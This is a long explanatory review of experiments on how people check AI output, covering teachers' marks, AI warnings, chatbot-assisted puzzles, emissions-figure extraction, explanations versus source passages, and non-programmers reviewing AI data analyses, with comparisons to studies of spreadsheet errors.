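The estimates in the last column adjust for teachers' subject, county, experience and other characteristics. Goulas and colleagues report the adjusted effect for harsh marks, which is 22% of the gap under a colleague's mark. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

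Most of the failure had nothing to do with AI. If every teacher had either copied the harsh 5 or given the correct 8, these averages would mean that 46% copied the 5 when it came from a colleague and 53% when it came from the AI. Finding the fair mark required only counting the correct answers and doubling the total, but the typical teacher finished the whole survey in about seven minutes, for a 50-cent donation to charity, and some probably never counted. Others may have disagreed about what was fair, although the results held when the researchers moved the fair mark by a point in either direction.

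The experiment therefore measures teachers' willingness to overrule a mark more than their ability to detect a hidden error. In real marking, a teacher first has to work out which answers are correct.

The label made no detectable difference for lenient marks, but the gaps were larger than for harsh marks, whoever had supposedly given the mark. Teachers tended to mark generously, which, as Silicon Canals pointed out in a close reading of the paper, brings a mark closer to a fair 8 but further from a fair 2. The interval for lenient marks is also wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. An analysis of both versions together gives better evidence that direction matters, because the AI label widened the gap significantly more for harsh marks than for lenient ones.

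In this experiment, labelling a grade as machine-generated did not make teachers check it more or less carefully, even though they were somewhat reluctant to let AI grade. Their average willingness was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5.

### Why harsh marks survived

Goulas and colleagues think that teachers took strictness as a sign of competence. After entering their mark, the teachers rated the grader's ability, responsibility, fairness and intentions, and how well they understood its reasoning. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a treatment into a part that runs through a measured belief and a remainder:

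total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

Here *a* is the change in the belief that the label produces, and *b* is the change in the gap associated with a change in the belief, among teachers who saw the same label. For harsh marks, the part of the effect that ran through perceived ability was 0.218, or 73% of the total of 0.30, and the part that ran through perceived responsibility was 0.143, or 47%. These percentages add up to more than 100 because the researchers tested each belief separately and the beliefs overlap. For lenient marks, all five parts were negative, which the researchers take to mean that a low opinion of the AI led teachers to correct it more.

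This analysis can show that the ratings and marks fit a proposed explanation, but not that the beliefs caused the marks. The labels were assigned at random but the beliefs were not, so some other trait could have influenced both a teacher's opinion of the grader and the mark. Teachers also gave their ratings after their marks, and as Silicon Canals noted, someone who has just let a low mark stand has a reason to speak well of whoever gave it.

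A more awkward problem is that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even for harsh marks, though the gap was smaller than for lenient ones. This makes *a* negative, so *a* × *b* can be positive only if *b* is also negative, which would mean that teachers who thought more highly of the grader corrected more. The proposed explanation requires that they corrected less. The effect of the label on harsh marks is much better supported than this explanation for it.

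A stronger test would randomly vary what teachers know about the grader, such as its past accuracy. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered a follow-up to test whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

The AI label had a significant effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It had no significant effect among those who were older, had no postgraduate degree, taught science or felt less confident. Rigissa Megalokonomou called this pattern "counterintuitive and concerning" in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026). The intervals for some of these groups overlap, so the differences may be partly due to chance, and the paper advises caution about them.

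### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

Megalokonomou also said that it is not enough to tell people AI can be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants pretended to be clinicians and sorted images of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. They first sorted 60 samples with suggestions from a simulated AI. The AI was right on 50 and wrong on the other 10, which all had the same 60-to-40 mixture of colours. Participants then sorted 25 more samples without the AI.

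In the first experiment, with 175 university students, the researchers told some that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest nothing about its accuracy. In the second, half of 198 online participants read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but received no recommendations.

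| Experiment and group | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on the same mixture later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told nothing | 29% | 19% |
| 2: warned | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2: not warned | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3: warned | 32% | 15% |
| 3: not warned | 35% | 24% |
| 3: warned, no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

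Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that it is better to emphasise the AI's errors than its accuracy. The difference between the two informed groups was in that direction but was not significant. The only significant difference between groups was between students told "20% wrong" and students told nothing, in the second half of the session with AI.

The general warning nearly halved the errors in the second experiment but had almost no effect in the third while the AI was on. Experiments of this size could produce both results if the warning had a real but modest effect. Weighting the two by their precision gives a reduction of roughly 9 percentage points. In the third experiment, warned participants still made errors on these samples eight times as often as people who had no AI.

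In the third experiment, participants using the AI made an average of about 3.8 errors across all 60 samples if they were warned and 3.9 if they were not, while people working alone made 1.9. The AI roughly doubled the number of errors because people could already do the task almost perfectly, so its 50 correct suggestions helped them little. For this task, removing the AI reduced errors far more than any warning did. Radiologists looking for aneurysms have more to gain from a program, because it can find some that they would miss.

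In the third experiment, more than 80% of the participants in both AI groups said they had noticed the AI make mistakes, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still followed it on about a third of the samples where it was wrong, so ignorance of its failings does not explain the errors. People who get a general warning have often already worked out that the AI makes mistakes, and the warning doesn't identify which suggestions to reject.

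The warning may do more to limit the errors people learn from the AI. In the third experiment, after the suggestions stopped, unwarned participants still made significantly more errors than the group without AI, while warned participants did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other at that stage, so this benefit is also uncertain. The participants were students and online volunteers dealing with an invented disease, and a clinician might take a warning more seriously when a patient could be harmed.

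### What people say about checking

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Seventy per cent thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked its results at least sometimes.

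This is compatible with how people behave in experiments, because the 75% who said they check "at least sometimes" would include someone who looks up one answer in twenty. Only 13% said they always checked, and only 25% mentioned comparing the answer with another source. By checking, some respondents meant reading the answer for tone and grammar. People may also have overstated their checking, since it is fairly clear from the question which response sounds responsible.

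About 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This saves effort but, as Kelley and colleagues point out, fails when the error is hard to spot. It would not have helped a doctor with a sensible-looking draft about a stomach virus. Other respondents skipped checks because the task did not matter or because checking would take up the time they had hoped to save.

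The survey also asked people to highlight words they liked or disliked in sample notices. They disliked general statements that AI can make mistakes and preferred instructions such as "Double-check for accuracy!", though some wanted to know how. These preferences don't show which notice would help people catch more errors. In Skitka's flight simulator, putting the word "Verify" on every instruction made no difference.

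### Paying for right answers

If people skip checks because checking takes effort, paying them to be right should help. Two sets of experiments tried this, though the participants were using AI to answer questions and had not been assigned to review its work.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

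In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71% when the chatbot's answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on just over half the puzzles, and when they opened it and its answer was wrong, they gave that answer 80% of the time. They also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for the people working alone. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

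The 80% figure overstates how persuasive the chatbot was. People working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, often by choosing the tempting answer, so many who matched the chatbot's wrong answer would have reached it anyway. A matching answer also doesn't show how carefully the person checked it. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. If people keep using the chatbot in the same way, these figures imply that access to it improves average results when it is right more than about 36% of the time.

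In the second experiment, a 30-second limit per puzzle made people less accurate but no more likely to follow wrong answers. They followed wrong answers 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw in the chat, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. Because the same participants received both pay and feedback, we cannot tell from the experiment which one helped. Feedback may have mattered a great deal, since it showed participants that the chatbot was unreliable. People who check a machine's answers at work often never learn this.

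| | Without pay or feedback | With pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Solved alone | 42% | 64% |
| Solved when the chatbot was right | 69% | 81% |
| Solved when the chatbot was wrong | 31% | 46% |

Pay and feedback improved people's scores in every row, including on the one puzzle that each person solved alone. But they didn't reduce the harm from the chatbot's mistakes. When the chatbot was wrong, people with pay and feedback scored 19 percentage points lower than when they worked alone, while the other group scored 12 points lower.

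*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examined whether people would decline to answer questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six of these questions. The researchers chose a model that nearly always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%.

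Among unpaid participants, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for those with AI. The AI must therefore have led some people to give up answers they would have got right, as well as replacing "I don't know" with wrong answers.

Three of the experiments offered some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and left their pay unchanged if they declined. In the experiment that reminded them of this before every question, payment had these effects:

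| | No pay | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Declined, without AI | 32% | 41% |
| Declined, with AI available | 2% | 8% |
| Correct, without AI | 28% | 27% |
| Correct, with AI available | 11% | 16% |

Paid participants also consulted the AI less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Under the payment rule, the averages still work out to a loss of about 36 cents per person with AI available and 3 cents without it, while participants who declined every question would have lost nothing.

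Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain this, because the AI's advice was usually wrong. But nobody told the participants that. Someone who knows only that chatbots are often right about films has a fair reason to accept an answer, and some of the leading models the researchers tried did get most of these questions right. The participants also had nothing on the screen to check a colour against. The researchers did not record whether those who rejected the AI's answer had looked it up elsewhere, and they have not yet tested whether people just as readily stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right.

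## Checking extracted figures against company reports

Someone checking a figure that a program has extracted from a company's report is better placed than the people who asked a chatbot about film details, because the report contains the right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured how well people check such figures. In their study, 2,784 online workers in the United States saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the workers judged whether the value was right.

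One screen showed the emissions of a company called Jelmoli below the statement "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Companies report emissions in categories called scopes. Scope 1 covers a company's own operations, Scope 2 the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions, such as those from business travel. To check the statement, a participant had to find the Scope 3 row, follow it to the 2020 column, read 533 there and click "Correct". The same row gave 869 for 2019, a neighbouring number that a program could pick up by mistake. The bottom of the screen listed rules for valid figures. For example, a figure had to cover the whole company and be an amount in tonnes, not a percentage.

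The researchers wrote the values themselves, without AI, and based the wrong ones on errors that language models had made with such tables in earlier work. Experts had already established the correct values.

Each participant judged ten tables. Everyone saw the same three first, then the other seven in random order, and four of those seven came with a wrong value. The researchers varied three things independently, which produced eight groups. Some participants had to correct any value they marked as wrong, while others only had to mark it. The first three values were all right for some participants and all wrong for others. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

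Only the last seven tables counted towards the scores, because the first three were part of the experiment's design:

accuracy = (wrong values rejected + right values accepted) / 7

Beck and colleagues also report "undercorrection", the share of wrong values that a participant accepted, which is 1 minus the detection rate. Their "overcorrection" is the false alarm rate.

### Errors that looking could not settle

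Participants caught 82% of the errors with altered digits and about 77% of those where the number was in the table but belonged to another year or scope. They caught 31% of the errors that they could see only by understanding one of the rules.

Participants did even worse on a table from BlackBerry, where the AI's value was correct but only 21% accepted it. To recognise it as correct, they needed to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions either from the average emissions of the local power grid or from the electricity contracts they have signed. If participants had guessed, about 50% would have accepted the value, so most of them seem to have shared a misunderstanding.

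These percentages come from very few tables, and the 31% apparently comes from just one. If each of the four wrong tables had a different type of error, participants caught about 67% of the errors overall. Their average accuracy was also about 67%, so they would have got the two remaining correct tables right about 90% of the time. On this rough reconstruction, they averaged about 83% on five of the seven tables, and two difficult ones lowered the overall average.

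Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, so haste doesn't explain the mistakes. Every screen also showed them the rules. More time or a reminder to look carefully might help someone who has read the wrong column, but would do little for someone who doesn't know which of two Scope 2 figures to use. Beck and colleagues point out that such errors could favour companies that report their emissions unclearly or misleadingly.

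### Having to supply the right value

Beck and colleagues expected people to report fewer errors if reporting one meant more work, just as survey respondents learn to avoid answers that lead to follow-up questions. Participants who had to type in the right value for each one they rejected did reject fewer of the AI's values. They missed more wrong values but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

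Suppose the requirement lowers the detection rate by *x* percentage points and the false alarm rate by *y*. With four wrong values and three right ones, accuracy changes by

(3*y* − 4*x*) / 7

so a fall of 6 points in detection and a fall of 8 points in false alarms cancel out exactly. In the terms of signal detection theory, this looks more like a higher criterion than a loss of sensitivity. One possible reason is that someone who has to supply the right value goes looking for it, and drops the objection if they can't find a better one.

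Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the system is wrong. If 5% of 200 values were wrong, the same two shifts would let through 0.6 more errors on average and prevent about 15 needless changes to correct values. A company that loses far more from a missed error than from a false alarm might still object.

The preprint's abstract overstates these results. Beck and colleagues wrote there that the requirement "reduced human engagement" and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions, but they did not mention the fall in false alarms or the effect on accuracy. In the results section, they described only a "weak tendency" for participants to save themselves work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) made the abstract more measured for the *Harvard Data Science Review* version but still left out the fall in false alarms.

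One suggestion is to have some people judge the values and others correct the ones they reject. The judges would then have no reason to avoid rejecting a value, since they wouldn't have to correct it. But the split would also remove any benefit of having to find the right value before objecting.

### Early errors, a bonus and opinions of AI

Participants who saw three wrong values at the start did no better or worse on the later tables than those who saw three right ones. They may have judged each table afresh, as Beck and colleagues suggest. But anyone who missed the early errors would have had no reason to become suspicious.

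The bonus made no difference either. It was a weak incentive, since an average participant had a one-in-ten chance of winning £0.75, worth about 7.5 pence on top of the £1.95 that everyone received. Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers did reject more wrong answers when they earned money for each right answer and also got feedback. But a larger bonus would not have helped participants understand how companies calculate Scope 2 emissions.

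Participants' opinions of AI predicted their results. A week before the task, the researchers asked some of them six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable opinions rejected more values, caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also raised more false alarms. In the preprint's abstract, Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance. They also describe "dangerous overreliance" among people who like automation, but they dropped "dangerous" from the journal version.

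This evidence does not give employers a strong reason to hire sceptics. Only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants (44%) had answered the questions, and something else about the sceptics may explain their scores. The mix of tables also favoured them, because four of the seven values were wrong and anyone who readily rejected values had a good chance of being right. With a system that was wrong 5% of the time, rejecting values as readily could lower their accuracy.

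Beck and colleagues had no group that extracted the values without an AI's suggestion, so they can't tell whether the suggestions helped or harmed. Their participants also had an easier job than most checkers, because they were given the right table instead of having to find it in a company's full report.

### The full document, passages or an explanation

Software can reduce this search by showing the checker part of the source, or by explaining why an answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared both methods with giving people the full document. Their 162 participants, again online workers, checked answers that an AI had extracted from three popular articles about endangered animals. Each article had five answers, such as the location of the study, the threats to the animal and the main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were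 wrong. One placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

A third of the participants could open the full article and search it. Another third saw the three paragraphs from the article that a standard search formula ranked closest in wording to the answer. The remaining third saw a language model's explanation. The last two groups couldn't open the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
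|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers detected | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The first three rows are the averages that Irons and colleagues report. The last two follow from them. If *w* is the share of wrong answers, then

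detection rate = ½ [1 + (accuracy − acceptance) / *w*]

and with *w* = 0.3, the explanation group detected ½ [1 + (0.808 − 0.865) / 0.3], or about 41%. In their own analysis, Irons and colleagues confirm that this group did significantly worse on wrong answers than each of the others.

The overall accuracy of the three groups did not differ significantly. Explanations saved 20 seconds per answer, but people who had them missed well over half of the errors, and made up for it by almost never rejecting a right answer. The table implies a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.0 with the full article, 1.9 with passages and 1.8 with explanations, while the criterion rises from 0.4 with the full article to 1.2 with explanations. These rough figures, based on group averages, suggest that explanations mainly made people less willing to reject an answer.

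Participants didn't notice that anything was wrong. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements. People who saw explanations trusted them no more than the other groups trusted the passages or the article. But they trusted the AI that had extracted the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other two groups.

The way the researchers produced the explanations probably made them look less helpful than they could be. Participants were told that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, right or wrong. Its explanations sometimes contradicted a wrong answer anyway. A model that had to give the case for and against each answer might mislead people less, and Irons and colleagues recommend testing this.

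Passages also have limits. For short answers such as a location, the type of support did not detectably affect accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did significantly better than those with explanations, and those with passages scored in between. Three paragraphs can confirm a listed threat to an animal but may not show that the list omits another. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which people using excerpts worked faster but missed more relevant information.

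The articles were short, which reduced the advantage of having someone find the right paragraph. In a 200-page company report, the search would probably save much more time but also be much more likely to pick the wrong page.

### Why explanations help in some tasks

Researchers had been arguing about explanations for years before this comparison. Some hoped that people who saw a machine's reasons would notice when those reasons made no sense. Many early experiments seemed to confirm this, because people scored higher with explanations. But the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded them to follow it would have raised their scores.

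To avoid this problem, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, and for logic questions it was a short argument written by a person.

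On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, an example of complementarity. Explanations did not raise accuracy further, and people who saw highlights for the AI's chosen answer scored 88%. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations for the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

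The book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes in that set. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have come to rely less on the AI. The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly.

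Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it, as in the rule for when a check is worth making. An explanation should therefore help if it makes checking take much less effort than doing the task alone. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

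Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, people accepted wrong exits less often if they could see the route. The same route written as directions ("left, up, right") didn't help, presumably because following it was laborious. In an additional test with 15 participants, the drawn route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and no one accepted a wrong exit.

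People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent. Anyone could solve a maze and earn this payment with enough effort, whereas the bonus in the emissions experiment required beating nine out of ten other people.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Bansal's explanations failed because they saved people little work. Most people can judge a short review by reading it, and checking an argument about a logic question takes about as much thought as answering the question. This explains why the explanations didn't help, but it doesn't fully explain why they made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Explaining that seems to require Bansal's own account, that an answer is more persuasive when it comes with a reason.

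In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023), who both worked on Bansal's study, argue that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, a principle that covers both sets of results. Whether the explanation accurately describes the AI's reasoning matters much less for a single decision. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights where a trusted biography says so, the reader can confirm it at a glance. If it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the review may end by calling the film terrible.

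Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five, by their judgement, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. In 21 others, the explanation didn't let people verify the answer, and there was no such gain. The remaining three showed a gain, but they showed it without explanations too. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. A checkable explanation also isn't always enough. In the small and medium mazes, people could verify the route, but seeing it made no clear difference to how often they accepted a wrong exit.

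The maze experiments were also designed so that every wrong answer came with an explanation that exposed it, an advantage a real system may lack. A language model that extracts the wrong emissions figure can give a fluent reason for it, with nothing as visible as a maze wall to reveal the mistake. A passage copied from the report is safer than the model's own explanation because the model didn't write it, but it can still be the wrong passage.

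Fok and Weld describe a variation on the maze that resembles the problem with the BlackBerry table, in which a person must decide which of three exits has the shortest route. Drawing the route to the AI's chosen exit proves that the route exists, but not that it is the shortest. They predict that people would benefit only if shown the shortest route to each exit. Similarly, a link to the cell containing the AI's Scope 2 figure would confirm only that the number is in the report. A checker would also need to see the other Scope 2 figure and the rule for choosing between them. Nobody has yet tested whether showing checkers this additional information would raise the 21%.

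## Marketing staff reviewing an AI's data analysis

The correct emissions figure was somewhere in the company's report, so a checker could look for it. But nobody can look up the result of a new data analysis, so the checker has to judge the choices behind it, including which data the analyst used, which calculation they ran and what they left out.

Language models now analyze data for people who can't program. The model writes code, runs it and describes the results in ordinary language. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find the flaws in eight of these analyses. All ten had a degree and used marketing data at least once a month, but none had worked as a programmer or data scientist.

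The data covered 27 weeks of marketing and sales at a fictional television company. The tasks were ones a manager might set, such as explaining sudden peaks in sales. The AI revised its code until it ran, then wrote an account of its methods and results, which the researchers corrected wherever it didn't match the code. Participants saw only this account, so they couldn't find programming bugs. They could find bad decisions about how to do the analysis, and every analysis contained at least one.

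A highlighted note on each task warned participants that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words, which made it difficult to skip the reading. They earned $8, and the three best performers received another $6.

Participants caught no flaw consistently. Many flaws were each caught by only one participant, and no one caught some that could have led to a bad business decision. Lack of technical knowledge explains only part of this. Of the flaws reported, 72% involved technical content, so participants could follow some of the method. About 41% were flaws that a person could spot without special knowledge of statistics or marketing.

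### One price out of a range

One task asked how much sales would rise above average if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI reported only its sales prediction for $1,000. That can't answer the question, because finding the best price requires comparing predictions for several prices, and the best one might have been $850 or $1,150.

Five of the ten participants noticed the decision. Virk and Liu suspected that the others had overlooked it because it was buried in a paragraph. They ran a second survey with 18 new participants and newly generated analyses, with each step under its own heading. Each participant saw four analyses in this form and four that also listed two alternatives to every step.

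| Presentation | Noticed that the AI had tested only one price |
|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

The alternatives were often technical. For example, the alternatives to the statistical model the AI had chosen to predict sales included gradient boosting and support vector regression, two other prediction methods. Someone trying to work out what these are has less attention left to notice a simple flaw.

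These groups are too small to be conclusive. If the presentation made no difference, a gap at least as wide as 8 of 9 against 4 of 9 would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The price flaw was also the only one that separate steps made much easier to find. On four of the other tasks, participants who saw alternatives found the most flaws by a large margin, even though those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Reading about other options may have made them more willing to question the AI's choices in general.

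Separate steps take little effort to provide, so on this evidence they are worth trying. Alternatives would probably work better if the reader could judge them. In the price task, an alternative could have been to test every price from $800 to $1,200 in $50 steps.

Dividing the work into steps doesn't ensure that people check each one. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, surveyed 63 people who had spent about 15 minutes with an AI system for literature reviews. The system stopped at three points until the user approved its work. Asked afterwards how much they trusted its summaries without further human checking, 35% answered 4 or 5 out of 5. The survey didn't measure whether they skipped checks, but people who are required to approve an AI's work can clearly still have a good deal of trust in its unchecked output.

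### What the AI left out

Participants reported wrong statements more often than omissions. When the AI chose factors to help predict sales, it left out the delayed effect of marketing, such as when an advertisement seen this week leads someone to buy a television next month. Nobody named a factor that it should have added. When it explained the peaks in sales, it ignored holidays, and most participants missed this even though they worked in marketing. When it looked for the best level of advertising and other spending, it considered only levels within the company's past range. No one pointed out that this excluded the obvious option of spending more than ever before.

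As with the draft reply about a stomach virus, these cases contained no wrong statement for readers to notice, and there is no clear limit to what an analysis might have left out. AI reviewers also have trouble with missing elements.

The price flaw was partly an omission, since the AI had left out every price but one. But the task specified the price range, so a reader could compare the company's request with the AI's analysis. The task about sales peaks, however, did not mention holidays. People seem to find an omission more easily when something in front of them shows what a complete answer would contain.

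This suggests asking people to write down what they expect before reading the analysis. A marketer who had listed likely causes of a sales peak would probably have included holidays, and would then have noticed that the analysis left them out. Forming an opinion first did not help the doctors who listened to heart sounds, but those doctors were unsure of the answer. Marketers already know about holidays. Virk and Liu did not test asking people for their expectations first. Their participants restated the AI's method instead, which may have kept their attention on what the AI had done.

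An omission can also make a correct number useless. To choose between two statistical models, the AI compared their mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales. It recommended the model with the lower error, about 133,936,095. The square root, about 11,573, is roughly the size of a typical error in the same units as sales. That would be excellent if average sales were a million and terrible if they were 10,000, but the AI didn't report the average. The recommended model was the better of the two, but both could have been too inaccurate to use. A chief marketing officer among the participants complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

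Five of Virk and Liu's ten participants noticed the price flaw, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. The study had no group without the warning or the bonus, so we can't tell whether either helped. The analyses came from Llama 3.1, released in 2024, and a current model might well test the whole price range. Its remaining errors could be harder to spot and would also be rarer. The participants were looking for flaws in analyses that all had them, which is easier than staying alert when most of the work is sound.

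### Analysts who could see the data

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 engineers, programme managers, data analysts and consultants at a large software company check the work of Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that writes and runs code. The participants, who all had experience of data analysis, made 52 checks in total, 39 of them on analyses that contained errors. Unlike the marketing staff, they could read the code, open the original data and see the table that each calculation produced.

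One question was how many items bought in November customers had returned. The company was worried about quality, so it wanted to know how many different products had come back, but the AI added up the units. In the researchers' illustration of this task, the AI's answer is 5 and the correct answer is 2. The code runs without an error message, and 5 is the number of units returned, so only someone who compares the calculation with the purpose of the question would notice the mistake.

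In 41 of the 52 checks, analysts began by reading the AI's explanation or code to find out what it had done. When they noticed something odd, they turned to the data slightly more than half the time. Looking at the data helped them find omissions. For example, when asked for the top-rated Nivea products, the AI left out everything under the brand name "Nivea Men". This wasn't apparent from the AI's top five, but one analyst discovered it by looking through the original table.

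Analysts also tended to notice errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, it wrongly assumed that a column headed "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year, but it wrote this assumption down, so the analysts could check it. Gu and colleagues did not deliberately vary whether the AI stated its assumptions, so the errors may have been easier to find in the tasks where it did.

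Access to the data did not always help analysts catch the AI's mistakes. One analyst went through the original orders for the returned-items question, but relied on the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be. The analyst therefore repeated the AI's mistake, found that the two answers matched, and approved the result.

Gu and colleagues studied how people check an AI's analysis and did not calculate a detection rate. Their results can't show that technical training makes people better at checking, because the analysts also had far more to look at than the marketing staff. Knowing Python, the language of the AI's code, was not essential. One analyst with no experience of it translated the steps into a database language they knew and compared them with the AI's explanation.

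### Errors in spreadsheets that people made

It would be unfair to judge these checkers against perfection, since people also make and miss errors in ordinary spreadsheets. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has collected the evidence. According to Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, people working alone in 14 laboratory studies made errors in an average of 3.9% of cells. If a final figure depends on *n* cells, each with an independent chance *e* of being wrong, then

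chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* at 3.9%, this comes to 63% for 25 cells and 98% for 100.

Across nine experiments with more than 1,000 people, inspectors found an average of 60% of spreadsheet errors. In one experiment that Panko cites, experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than inexperienced ones but found no more errors. The marketing staff who spotted the price flaw half the time were therefore not unusually poor checkers, and their difficulty was not unique to checking an AI's work.

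Most spreadsheet experiments use seeded errors, which may be easier to find than natural ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) avoided this problem by using spreadsheets in which students had made their own mistakes. Other students found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%. They found 69% of execution errors, such as typing the wrong number, but only 48% of planning errors, where the spreadsheet's author had the wrong calculation in mind.

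The flaws in the marketing analyses resemble planning errors. The code that tested a single price matched the AI's description of it, so comparing the two would not have revealed the flaw. Error-checking software is little help with such mistakes. Aurigemma and Panko had five students judge whether two programs, one of them built into Excel, had usefully flagged each of the 97 errors. The students said yes in only 5 of 970 judgments.

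Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, explains that software has particular trouble detecting omissions because they leave nothing to flag, as when someone forgets one of a company's ten main costs. He thought it unlikely that a blank row would reveal the omission, as some defenders of these tools had suggested.

People don't always do badly with omissions, however. In an experiment by Warren Anderson that Aurigemma and Panko describe, 65 people inspected a spreadsheet with 15 seeded errors. On average, 37% of them found any given error, but 58% found a formula that omitted a variable, the highest rate for any error listed. The surrounding material may again have shown what was missing, since a reader can compare a formula with the inputs on the same sheet, but there is no such clue to a cost that the sheet's author never thought of.

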